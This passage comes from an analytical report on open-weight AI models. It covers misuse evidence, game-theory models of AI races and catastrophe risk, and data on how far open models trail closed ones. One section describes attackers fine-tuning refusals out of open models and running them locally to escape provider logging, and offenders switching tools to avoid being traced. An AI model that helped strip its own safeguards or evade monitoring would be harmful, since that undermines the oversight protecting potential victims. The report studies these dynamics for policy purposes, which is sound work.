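Victims' reports avoid part of this problem, since a victim can come forward whatever software the offender used. Under-18s in the UK can report sexual images of themselves through Report Remove. In the first half of 2026, it received 420 reports of images that the children believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026). This suggests that the harm is growing, though some of the images came from ordinary editing software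 and many children never report anything. We can't tell from these figures how much of the growth comes from open models.

### Whether monitoring deterred attackers

Monitoring may also prevent crimes that never appear in any record. The security writer Joshua Saxe argued this in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, published soon after GLM-5.2 came out. He accepted that attackers could open fake accounts with closed providers and trick the models into helping. But the provider logged everything they did, so an attacker discovered later would have exposed their methods and targets. He thought this risk had helped to limit attackers' use of AI agents. GLM-5.2 removed that risk, because a group could train away the refusals and run the model on eight data-centre chips of its own. He expected criminals to start selling access to such models on a black market.

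The best evidence for his argument comes from a different crime. The dark-web forums ban members for using Grok because they fear being traced, so logging affects what these offenders do. Luciferus also fits his prediction of a black market, although criminals were already selling uncensored chatbots before GLM-5.2. But Luciferus's customers may not have escaped surveillance, because they send their requests to a server that a criminal controls, and Sophos couldn't verify the seller's promises about privacy.

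Other cases suggest that monitoring deters some people much less. The espionage group used Claude despite Anthropic's logs, perhaps because its members were outside the reach of American police and thought a leading model's abilities were worth the risk. The users who asked Grok to undress women often did so publicly, apparently without fearing consequences. A reader of Saxe's post was surprised that attackers hadn't already widely adopted DeepSeek's V4 models. The reader suggested this was because large models are still hard to run, and attackers who use one through a hosting company again risk being monitored.

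The dark-web forums show offenders choosing open models to avoid being traced, but not how many would have given up without them. An offender who would otherwise have used Grok becomes harder to catch by moving to a home computer, and so may continue for longer. The number of crimes rises straight away only when the offender would have been too afraid to use Grok at all.

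## Theoretical models: how openness could speed up or slow down an AI race

Fraud, savings and scientific papers are direct effects of people using open-weight models. Open releases may also change how AI developers behave, including developers that do not release their own models' weights. If a free model lets competitors catch up, a leading company may spend more on its next model or cut short its safety tests. The resulting harm would not appear in download counts or police files, and it could be larger than all the direct effects combined.

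Economists and philosophers have studied how openness could affect an AI race mainly with formal models, simple mathematical games in which imaginary developers choose how fast and how carefully to work. These games can show which assumptions lead to the conclusion that openness makes a race more dangerous and which lead to the opposite conclusion, but they can't show how releases have affected the pace of AI.

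### Bostrom's argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), made an early and influential case that openness could make an AI race worse. He used "openness" mainly to mean releasing source code promptly and publishing algorithms and findings freely. His argument fits today's open-weight releases imperfectly because he didn't discuss trained weights separately, and a company can publish weights while keeping its methods secret.

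Bostrom thought almost any kind of openness was desirable in the short run, because code and ideas don't run out when more people use them. Over a longer period, he thought the effect depended on who decides. If a law or custom pushes every developer to be open, they all earn less from their inventions and may invest less in new ones. If one developer chooses to be open for its own reasons, most of that effect disappears, and Bostrom guessed that progress would speed up a little.

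His main worry was about the final stage before somebody builds AI far more capable than people. Developers who share the same algorithms differ mainly in their computing power and data, so more of them would be close to the front. If a finished system needs six months of extra work before its developer can control it, a team with a two-year lead can do that work and still be first, but a team with a two-month lead would lose first place to a less careful one. The same problem arises if a safe system runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. Having more contenders also makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without safeguards.

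This argument is about how close the race is. Bostrom expected extra openness to have only a modest effect on how fast AI advances.

He also judged each kind of openness separately. He thought sharing safety techniques was unambiguously good, provided it didn't reveal too much else, and he generally welcomed openness about a developer's goals and governance. He saw openness about capabilities as mixed, because it helps society prepare but may intensify the race. He thought sharing code and scientific findings was most likely to help competitors catch up.

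Bostrom also gave several arguments for openness. Outside researchers can examine an open system, and they may be less likely than its builders to fool themselves about its safety. Openness makes it harder for a small group to monopolise advanced AI. Developers who expect to share in the benefits even if they lose the race have less reason to rush. Openness may also do little harm in the early years, because whatever a lab publishes long before the decisive stage would have spread by then anyway. A lab could therefore publish now and close later, but while it keeps that option, any promise it makes to share isn't credible.

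Even if openness speeds up AI, people can disagree about whether that is a harm. Someone who cares mostly about people alive today has a reason to want the benefits early, since almost 1% of the population dies each year. Someone who gives equal weight to future generations will care more about avoiding a catastrophe that would prevent those generations from existing.

### The race as a game

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, had already described such a race mathematically, in a report that became a journal article in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and the game has these parts:

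- There are *n* teams. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ.
- Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow it down. The highest score wins.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − *s*.
- Winning safely is worth 1 to a team and a disaster is worth 0. If another team wins safely, the outcome is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

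µ is the largest possible capability gap between teams, relative to what a team can gain by skimping on safety. When µ is small, a weak team can overtake a strong one by taking risks.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team would gain by changing its own safety level alone. In the simplest case, everyone knows everyone's capability. If the leader has a capability advantage of Δ and a safety level of *s*, the runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. It would then get about *s* − Δ from winning, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* from losing. Overtaking isn't worthwhile if the leader's safety level is at most Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity (*e*) at 0.5, a leader ahead by 0.4 chooses a safety level of 0.8, which leaves a 20% risk of disaster. If its lead halves to 0.2,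 its safety level falls to 0.4 and the risk rises to 60%.

Averaging over all the leads that could arise gives the published formula for the overall risk when µ is at least as large as *e*:

risk = 1 − µ / (*e*(*n* + 1)) + (µ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹ / (*e*(*n* + 1)µⁿ)

With µ = 1 and *e* = 0.5, two teams and then five teams give:

two teams: 1 − 0.667 + 0.083 = 0.42

five teams: 1 − 0.333 + 0.005 = 0.67

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the risk when each team knows only its own capability, and when no team knows even its own. The table applies their formulas to a race in which capabilities differ little (µ = 1) and one in which they differ a lot (µ = 5), with enmity at 0.5 in both.

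| What teams know | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 5, two teams | µ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more risk, but not when capabilities differ a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

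### Adding open weights to the game

This game doesn't include a decision about whether to publish, so the natural way to represent open weights is to add teams and shrink the differences between them. If a release turns a race between two very unequal teams into one between five similar teams, with capabilities public throughout, the risk rises from 10% to 67%. These percentages illustrate Bostrom's worry, but they come from values chosen for illustration.

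The result depends first on whether a release adds contenders. A team counts towards *n* only if it could build the decisive system itself. That excludes a company that fine-tunes Kimi K3 to answer customers' emails, and most of the thousands of people who download uncensored models. Weights don't come with the data centres needed to train a frontier model, so a release may add hardly any contenders even if it gains an enormous number of users. It could more plausibly narrow the gaps between existing contenders, because a developer that is behind can build on a stronger model or copy its outputs.

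The calculation also holds enmity fixed, but Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technologies and discoveries among the ways to reduce it. If enmity fell from 0.5 to 0.2, five similar teams would run a 39% risk of disaster, slightly less than the 42% for two similar teams at the original enmity. The five-team race would still be more dangerous if enmity stayed above about 0.22.

That is a large fall to expect from publishing weights. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the same game a pledge by each team to give part of the prize to good causes if it wins. Even if every team valued those causes as highly as its own profits, the teams would have to pledge 60% of the prize to bring enmity down from 0.5 to 0.2. An open-weight release gives competitors today's model but no claim on the profits from the winning system.

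### Knowing where rivals stand

Published weights also reveal how capable a competitor's model is, since anyone can test it thoroughly. In the table, that knowledge makes races between similar teams safer but races between unequal teams more dangerous. In a preliminary draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) thought this danger came partly from the original game's extreme assumption that the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. When they let luck affect a race between two teams, public knowledge was often safer than private knowledge, because teams that discover a wide gap compete less. Public knowledge remained more dangerous only when tiny advantages nearly guaranteed victory.

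In the original game, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. In the revised version, the loser's can too. This raises the risk at plausible settings, because the loser tends to be the weaker team, which cuts more corners, and because each team relies on the other to be careful. The revised version is closer to the situation with open weights, where a model months behind the frontier can still do damage. But it includes only two teams, and neither can publish a model.

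Models also differ on whether a narrow gap is dangerous. Emery and colleagues cite a game by Stafford and others in which a wider gap raises the risk of disaster when enmity is high. If bitter rivals behave that way, an open release that lets the weaker one catch up could make the race safer.

### Prizes, shared danger and ideal open source

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) contains the formal model closest to the question. In this model, each lab decides how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all of them, but a lab that finishes earlier has a better chance of a commercial prize. Each lab therefore weighs everything it gains by being ahead against only part of the danger it adds.

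Gan summarises a lab's impatience in one number, the hurdle. It is the reduction in hazard that a month's delay must bring before the lab will accept the delay:

hurdle = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

Here *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the rate at which they discount future income, κ is how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three labs and Gan's values, discounting and the uncounted danger contribute 0.75% a month and the contest for the prize contributes 7.5%, for a total of about 8.3%. If one rule bound all three labs, the hurdle would be 0.25%.

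| Labs | Hurdle per month | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four, racing | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three, one common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The takeoff period runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The percentages describe a scenario, and Gan took the 75% chance of catastrophe from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the starting risk is 25% instead, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%.

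If open weights add labs, the analysis so far supports the critics of openness. But Gan also analyses the case where every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, which the paper calls open source in its ideal form. No lab can then get ahead, so the contest disappears. Each lab's research also advances everyone's frontier, so each lab bears all the danger its own research adds. The labs then voluntarily slow to the pace of the common rule.

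This seems to contradict the earlier game, in which smaller gaps made teams more reckless, but the two models differ in whether a lab can win by hurrying. In the earlier game, a team just behind its rival can take the lead by cutting its safety a little, whereas in Gan's ideal case, hurrying moves everyone forward together. Partial openness may therefore be worse than either extreme, because the labs are close and one can still get ahead by hurrying.

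Real releases fall far short of the ideal. Gan notes that they are delayed, that labs keep some research private, and that published findings reach foreign rivals, which the game leaves out. If labs published everything four months late, Gan's value for κ would still multiply a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.35, or by about 1.7 with a seven-month delay. Gan's result also concerns shared findings, which an open-weight release needn't include, so it doesn't automatically support releasing open weights.

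### Fragmentation and pacing

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that split a fixed pool of resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the pool, more of it goes to speed and the risk rises. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect the outcome to be worse than nothing. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm may as well try to win (quoted in UChicago Harris, 2026).

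The firms in this game choose how to trade speed against safety, and the game leaves out whether they release their models openly. A free AI model could still affect them by letting new firms in, which is dangerous, or by saving existing firms money. In the game, extra resources always bring powerful AI sooner. They can also make it safer when there are few firms, because each can then spend more on safety as well as speed, but with many firms they make it less safe.

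Other researchers have asked when rivals would slow down voluntarily. The question became practical in September 2026, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing capability growth so that safety work can catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon voiced support. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms whose capabilities can exceed a steadily improving level of safety. The further the leading firm's capabilities exceed that level, the greater the chance of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If that danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, only pacing is stable. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

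When the firms set their own pace, the one behind always races, while the leader pauses at a chosen distance above the safety level until its rival or safety catches up. The game doesn't include open weights, but a release that helped the follower would end the leader's pause sooner. Once the firms are tied, both pause if they are only slightly above the safety level, but both may race if they are far above it.

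Pacing is also harder when firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm that cheats can build a longer lead before its rival responds. Open weights only partly solve this problem, since they let a competitor inspect the model a company has released but not the one it is training.

Two months earlier, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, had studied firms that cannot restart once they stop. In one version, each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. If trust is low enough, neither firm stops and disaster is certain. Faster news about the rival usually helps, but at middling levels of trust it can make matters worse, because each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped. This model, too, has two firms and does not include open weights.

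### Games in which openness is a choice

Other papers treat openness as a decision but leave out the race. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that builds a general AI model, decides how open to make it, and shares the proceeds with a specialist that adapts it. In this setup, the better the original model is, the more its developer prefers to keep it closed, because the developer can charge for access without the specialist's improvements. That fits the 2026 market, where the strongest models are closed and the companies slightly behind publish weights. Theoretical models of AI races mostly concern leaders, so they may be a poor guide to releases by followers.

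*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) adds a rival that wants to win the specialist as a customer. Information that helps the specialist adapt one company's AI also makes the rival's AI easier to use, so the company has to weigh the two effects. If a law requires full openness, a dominant company may give up on keeping the customer and raise its price while it still can. Openness affects investment and prices in this model, but the model doesn't include a race to build a decisive system or the possibility of a disaster.

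Competition doesn't always reduce safety, either. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) modelled firms that build ordinary products on somebody else's AI and pay for its mistakes, such as a travel agency whose chatbot gives bad legal advice. Competition generally led these firms to invest more in safety than would have maximised the industry's profits. The result covers everyday errors at firms that aren't racing to be first. A large share of businesses that use open-weight models are probably in this position.

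### How a release could change the pace

An open release can affect the pace of frontier development through at least four channels. One is by helping laggards catch up, since a developer that starts from a rival's weights can put its training budget into improving them. This makes the field more crowded, but it doesn't move the frontier forward until a laggard overtakes the leader or the leader speeds up for fear of being overtaken. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms are more likely to deploy AI too early when their technologies are similar. Building on the same open model would make those technologies more alike.

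Leaders may then hurry to keep their lead. If a free equivalent will arrive in five months instead of ten, a company has less time to earn back what it spent, so it may launch sooner and begin the next model earlier. *Racing to Ruin* allows for this by assuming that a more advanced rival never weakens a firm's incentive to advance and may strengthen it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms lose money when their rival improves, but an extra step forward still raises their profits by the same proportion as before. Both papers therefore assume how strongly leaders react rather than deriving it from their models.

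Leading labs could even race less hard, because being first is worth less if customers can switch to a free model that is nearly as good. In Gan's calculations, halving the contest's sensitivity to an early finish cuts the share of computing power that three labs devote to capability from 50% to 8%, and the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. Doubling the sensitivity raises that share to 95%. A close free substitute also shortens the leader's lead, which has the opposite effect on the pace of the race.

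Openness also spreads methods, because developers often publish technical reports with their weights, and competitors can study a model's design, train on its outputs or experiment with it. An article in Lawfare argues that knowledge about AI leaks so readily that racing ahead often speeds up one's competitors. This can speed up the whole field even if nobody feels threatened, because labs spend less effort rediscovering what others know. But easy copying also gives firms a reason to wait. Choi and colleagues find that firms may delay deployment to learn from a rival's experience, and that too few then deploy.

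The remaining channel could slow the race. Cheap substitutes can reduce what leading companies earn, and therefore what they invest in the next model. Economists have long argued that temporary monopoly profits pay for innovation. Bostrom cites a growth model by Gilles Saint-Paul in which a philanthropist who gives inventions away can slow progress by driving out more commercial research than the gifts replace. *Flooding the AI Frontier*, by bturtel, who runs an AI start-up, applies the idea to China's open-weight models, arguing that companies have less reason to spend billions on training a model if a better one might appear tomorrow for free.

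bturtel's own answer is that several American companies have enough income from other businesses to continue even if AI loses money. Companies can also raise money from investors who care more about profits ten years away than about this year's prices. Closed models still took nearly all the spending that Nagle and Yue studied in 2025, so there was little lost revenue to cut into research at that time. After DeepSeek R1, use of both open and closed models grew and demand for computing power didn't fall, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*.

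### What decides the net effect

An invented example shows how little it takes to reverse the result. A leading lab earns $10 billion a year and spends half of it on research. Free substitutes then cut its revenue by 10%, to $9 billion, and the lab responds to the threat by raising research to 60% of revenue:

$9 billion × 60% = $5.4 billion

Research spending has risen by 8%, so the release has accelerated the frontier. If revenue falls by 20% and the lab responds in the same way, it spends $4.8 billion on research, 4% less than before. Research spending falls below its original level once the loss of revenue exceeds one-sixth, unless investors make up the shortfall.

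Shared methods can reverse the effect again. In Gan's model, quadrupling the computing power for research only doubles the speed of that research, so 4% less computing power would slow a lab by about 2%. If the lab also learned enough from other developers' releases to work 3% more efficiently, it would finish slightly faster than if nobody had published anything.

It also matters who publishes. A leader that publishes its best model gives up much of its advantage, so it has less of a lead to defend. A follower loses little by publishing, and the pressure falls on a leader that has shared nothing. Followers made most of the main releases of 2026, so pressure on the leader to hurry and lost revenue are more relevant than Gan's ideal of shared findings. These two effects oppose each other, and we can't tell from theory which is stronger without figures for how companies respond.

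A slower race might not be safer, either. The lab that lost 20% of its revenue could cut safety work instead of research, and the frontier would then advance at the old speed with less care. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' finding about resources suggests the same danger when only a few firms are competing.

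## Time series and events: signs that open releases have changed the pace

Theory can't settle whether free models push leading labs to hurry or leave them with less money for research, so the remaining evidence is what happened after open models came out. Several reactions are on record, including OpenAI's promise to bring some launches forward. But nobody has shown that frontier AI has advanced faster or slower than it would have without open weights.

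### How far open models trail

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. To measure how far open models trail, Epoch AI takes the best open model on each day and finds the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better. The lag averaged three months between January 2023 and October 2025. Epoch AI repeated the analysis for January to May 2026 and found a lag of four months.

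The rule favors open models. Epoch recalculates the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counts an open model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open model needed the higher score outright, the 2026 lag would be six months.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a simpler method and a different index. He counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as well as the open model to when the open model's weights came out. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind on release, DeepSeek R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026, while Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind on 1 December. A model falls further behind as it ages, so K3.1 Pro's lag had grown to 93 days by 3 December.

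Public benchmarks may overstate how close open models are to closed ones. An online comparison of 17 benchmarks in 2026 measured how long open models took to reach scores that closed models had reached first. The lag was 4 to 6 months on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on the eight private ones, whose questions are harder for developers to obtain. The most likely reason is that developers of open models put more effort into training for the public tests. Another possibility is that evaluators run open models through outside hosts to keep private questions secret, and a host with a faulty set-up can lower the score.

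| Measure | Open models' lag |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI's index, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 under the stricter rule) |
| Mozilla's estimate from the length of tasks models can complete, September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Nine public benchmarks, 2026 | 4–6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks, 2026 | 8–10 months |
| Raschka's five releases, 2024 to 2026 | 2–6 months |

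The UK's AISI found a lag of 4 to 7 months on hacking tests, which is within the same broad range. All these figures may understate the true lag, because closed labs sometimes have stronger unreleased models.

Estimates of the trend also conflict. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras and finds that the time open models take to match the first closed model of an era has halved with each one. Open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, and 4.8 months to match Anthropic's Opus 4.5. The comparison of 17 benchmarks suggests instead that the lag was shortest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. Another series, *How far behind is open-source AI?*, puts the longest lag, 9.8 months, at the release of DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, about a month before the shortest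 lag in the 17-benchmark comparison.

### Why a short lag doesn't mean a faster frontier

The lag depends on both how far behind open models are and how fast the leaders are moving:

lag in months ≈ gap in points ÷ points the frontier gains per month

If the frontier gains 2 points a month and open models are 8 points behind, the lag is 4 months. It falls to 2 months if open models halve the gap to 4 points. It also falls to 2 months if the frontier starts gaining 4 points a month and open models stay 8 points behind. Someone who sees only the lag can't tell these cases apart.

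Open models can also catch up because leading developers have slowed down. Cloutier and colleagues say OpenAI spent much of the time after GPT-4 making the model cheaper and faster instead of more capable. DeepSeek V3 had matched GPT-4o by December 2024, but OpenAI had already moved ahead again with o1.

Detecting acceleration requires measuring the frontier itself. Cloutier and colleagues measured the average time between frontier releases, which fell from 213 days in the first era to 120 in the second and 51 in the third. That is a large change, but the measure depends on the number of launches, and a company can split the same progress into more launches. The second era also began with o1-preview in September 2024, four months before R1, so R1 can't explain all of the drop from 213 to 120 days.

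### DeepSeek R1, January 2025

DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025, and the reactions to it are the best-documented case of an open release affecting a leading lab.

| Date | What happened | Connection with R1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 December 2024 | OpenAI announced o3 | None, since it came first |
| 27 January 2025 | Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value | Investors were reacting to R1, though other news also moved prices |
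| 27 January | OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to bring some releases forward | He was responding to R1 |
| 31 January | OpenAI released o3-mini | R1 may have affected the date |
| By 1 February | Altman said OpenAI needed a new open-source strategy | He said it in the aftermath of R1 |
| 5 August | OpenAI released gpt-oss with open weights | It followed the change of strategy |

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap* reports that Nvidia's shares fell by nearly 17% in one day. Investors were worried mainly about how cheaply DeepSeek said it had trained its models. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, Marco Taboga of Italy's central bank cites about $5.6 million for the computing behind the base model and $294,000 for a later stage of training, compared with an estimated $79 million for GPT-4. If a frontier model cost so little to train, labs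 would need far fewer chips. A closed model trained as cheaply would have raised the same worry, although the open weights let any company with enough chips offer R1, which held down its price.

Spending on chips rose, although investors had feared a fall, which would have slowed the race. Taboga reports that Nvidia took in $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 and $82 billion in the same months a year later. R1 may have contributed by making AI cheaper and so more widely used, but spending might have risen as much, or more, without it.

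The clearest sign of acceleration came from OpenAI's Sam Altman. In a post on 27 January, he called DeepSeek's R1 "impressive" and promised "much better models", according to Axios' *Altman calls DeepSeek's R1 "impressive" and promises better models* (2025). Business Standard's *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better* also quotes him as writing, "We will pull up some releases." Altman added that OpenAI would mostly continue with its existing research plan.

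Four days later OpenAI released o3-mini, which *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) calls a response to R1. OpenAI can't have developed it in response, because R1 had been out for only eleven days and OpenAI had already announced the larger o3 in December. R1 could at most have hastened the launch of a nearly finished model. The full o3 didn't reach customers until 16 April. OpenAI also cut its prices twice within days of R1's release, according to the same analysis.

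Releasing a finished model sooner can leave less time for safety tests, though it doesn't speed up the research behind the model. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it. They assume Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, which would mean it waited 114 days to release Fable, the general-access version. These figures come from two companies three years apart, and one depends on a guessed date, so they can't show that open models caused the shorter wait.

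R1's effect on openness is much better documented than its effect on speed. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) reports that Altman had made that admission by 1 February, and six months later the company released gpt-oss. Chinese companies changed course too. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* (2026) reports that Baidu went from no releases on the site in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025, while ByteDance and Tencent published eight to nine times as many as before. Some of this would have happened anyway, but R1's success evidently encouraged other open releases.

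Epoch's scores for OpenAI's models give a rough check on whether a leading lab progressed faster after R1.

| From | To | Points gained | Points per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, June 2023 | o1, December 2024 | 18.5 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | o1, December 2024 | 12.1 | 1.7 |
| o1, December 2024 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 9.4 | 1.2 |

OpenAI's pace after R1 was about a fifth faster than in the 18 months before it, but more than a quarter slower than in just the last seven of those months, because the jump to reasoning models dominates that shorter period. Neither comparison isolates R1's effect.

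### The withdrawals of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). In the same month, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, then the strongest open-weight model. The timing alone does not show that restricting a closed lab made room for an open competitor.

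The release dates suggest that GLM-5.2's launch during Anthropic's absence was a coincidence. According to Epoch AI's records, Z.ai released GLM-4.7 on 22 December 2025, GLM-5 on 11 February 2026 and GLM-5.1 on 7 April. A June release fitted this pattern of a new model roughly every two months. Z.ai must also have trained GLM-5.2 before the withdrawals. It might have moved the launch by a few days to take advantage of Anthropic's absence, but there is no public evidence that it did.

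The withdrawals could have led some of Anthropic's customers to switch to open models. On Vercel's AI Gateway, open models' share of tokens rose from 11% in April to 29% in June. But the withdrawals began almost halfway through June, and monthly totals don't show whether customers switched because they lost access to a model or because a new one attracted them.

Researchers looking for causes can still learn something from this episode, because the government, not an AI company, chose the date. But the models were gone for only 19 days, too short a time to affect how fast anyone develops new ones.

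### Kimi K3, July 2026

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. Unlike R1, it was not especially cheap. Taboga reports that a standard set of tests cost $2,437 to run on K3, 29% less than the $3,443 it cost on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 was about half as fast as Sol.

Shares in other Chinese developers fell most. Z.ai, which trades as Zhipu, lost 35.1% between 15 and 17 July and MiniMax lost 17.1%, compared with 4.6% for Nvidia. Futures linked to the value of Anthropic and OpenAI, then still private, fell by 1.8% and 5.0%. Investors seem to have seen K3 mainly as a threat to companies selling similar models. But chip shares were already falling, and fighting between the United States and Iran had flared up again, so Taboga doesn't treat these figures as K3's effect. The price changes also came before anyone outside Moonshot had the weights. Investors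 knew Moonshot planned to publish them, but the figures can't show how investors would have reacted to an equally good closed model.

American companies launched a rapid series of products after K3, but the timing alone doesn't show that all of them were reactions to it. The start-up Thinking Machines launched its first open model, Inkling, on 15 July, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. That was before K3's release, but a launch two days later would have looked like a response to it.

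Decisions about prices and openness are more likely to be real reactions to open releases, since a company can change them in days. On the weekend after K3's launch, Alibaba announced that it would publish the weights of its 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen 3.8, although it had usually kept its largest models closed. The timing suggests that K3 influenced the decision, but Alibaba may have made it earlier. In early August, *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs China* (Shao and Graylin, 2026) mentioned an 80% price cut by OpenAI. It compared OpenAI's cheap GPT-5.6 Luna with DeepSeek's V4 Flash, so if competition from an open model prompted the cut, DeepSeek was a more likely cause than K3.

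K3 also revived a policy debate and may have made it more urgent, but officials had already been considering restrictions for at least a year. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* quotes an Axios report that the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese AI labs on its trade blacklist in 2025, and had circulated draft rules on Chinese open models that summer. According to Mozilla, Washington had debated a ban and decided against one by September 2026.

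### How methods travel between labs

Open releases could also speed up the field by spreading useful methods. Developers have borrowed from one another, and in both directions between the United States and China. After the weights of Meta's LLaMA leaked in March 2023, developers produced many variants of it. That November, the Chinese start-up 01.AI used Llama's architecture for its Yi-34B model, though it trained its own weights. By November 2025, the American company Deep Cogito had made Cogito v2.1 by fine-tuning the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Hugging Face describes Cogito v2.1 as the leading US open-weight model at its launch.

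Research ideas have also spread. Lambert traces Gated Delta Networks, a technique for processing long texts with less computation, from its introduction in late 2024 to Kimi K3 in mid-2026. Alibaba's latest Qwen models use a related design. Moonshot says K3's new architecture and training methods together made it about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as Kimi K2.

If OpenAI or Anthropic adopted such methods, open publication would be advancing the frontier. Outsiders can't tell whether they have, because closed labs don't publish the designs of their leading models. The developers known to have adopted them were mostly catching up. University researchers also did much of the work on this technique and published it, so it could have spread without anyone releasing a large model's weights.

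Distillation transfers knowledge from closed models to open ones. In January 2025, OpenAI suggested that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold about 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed about 3.4 million of these to Moonshot, many of them on coding and tool use, which were later among the strengths of Moonshot's K3. Taboga notes that the accusations remain contested and that Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using such data for K3. Lambert thinks distillation contributed relatively little to K3.

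There are technical reasons to doubt that copying answers is enough. A model trained on another's outputs learns what to do in situations that the original encountered, but not how to recover from its own mistakes. Taboga gives a formula for how this problem grows. If the copy has a probability ε of departing from the original's path at each step, the chance that it does so at least once in a task of *T* steps is:

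1 − (1 − ε)^T

A model with a 1% chance of a departure at each step has about a 10% chance of at least one departure in a ten-step task and a 63% chance in a 100-step task. Distillation should therefore help more with short questions than with the long tasks that agents perform. Closed labs also hide most of their models' reasoning, which would be the most useful material to copy.

To the extent that distillation works, it helps other labs catch up faster but doesn't itself advance the frontier. A ban on publishing weights wouldn't stop it, since a lab can distil a competitor's model and sell the result as a closed service. Distillation could still speed up development indirectly if leading labs respond to faster copying by hurrying.

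### Looking for a slowdown

Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, wrote after K3's launch that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist". Lambert agrees. He expects investors to put less money into closed labs, in addition to the loss of profits that could have paid for new models. He thinks a slowdown would be good for society because it would allow more time to solve the problems that new capabilities create.

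If he is right, closed labs should be losing revenue or cutting their spending. They had lost market share by July 2026. According to Taboga, closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI accounted for 64% of OpenRouter's tokens in the week R1 came out and 23% eighteen months later. But total use grew so quickly that these companies' traffic still rose nearly fortyfold, from 0.34 trillion to 13.2 trillion tokens a week.

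The financial evidence is much the same. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's annualised revenue grew by more than $65 billion between May 2025 and August 2026. Shao and Graylin put the largest US technology companies' expected capital spending for 2026 at $1 trillion. The Anthropic and OpenAI futures fell only slightly after K3's launch, which doesn't suggest that investors were about to abandon either company.

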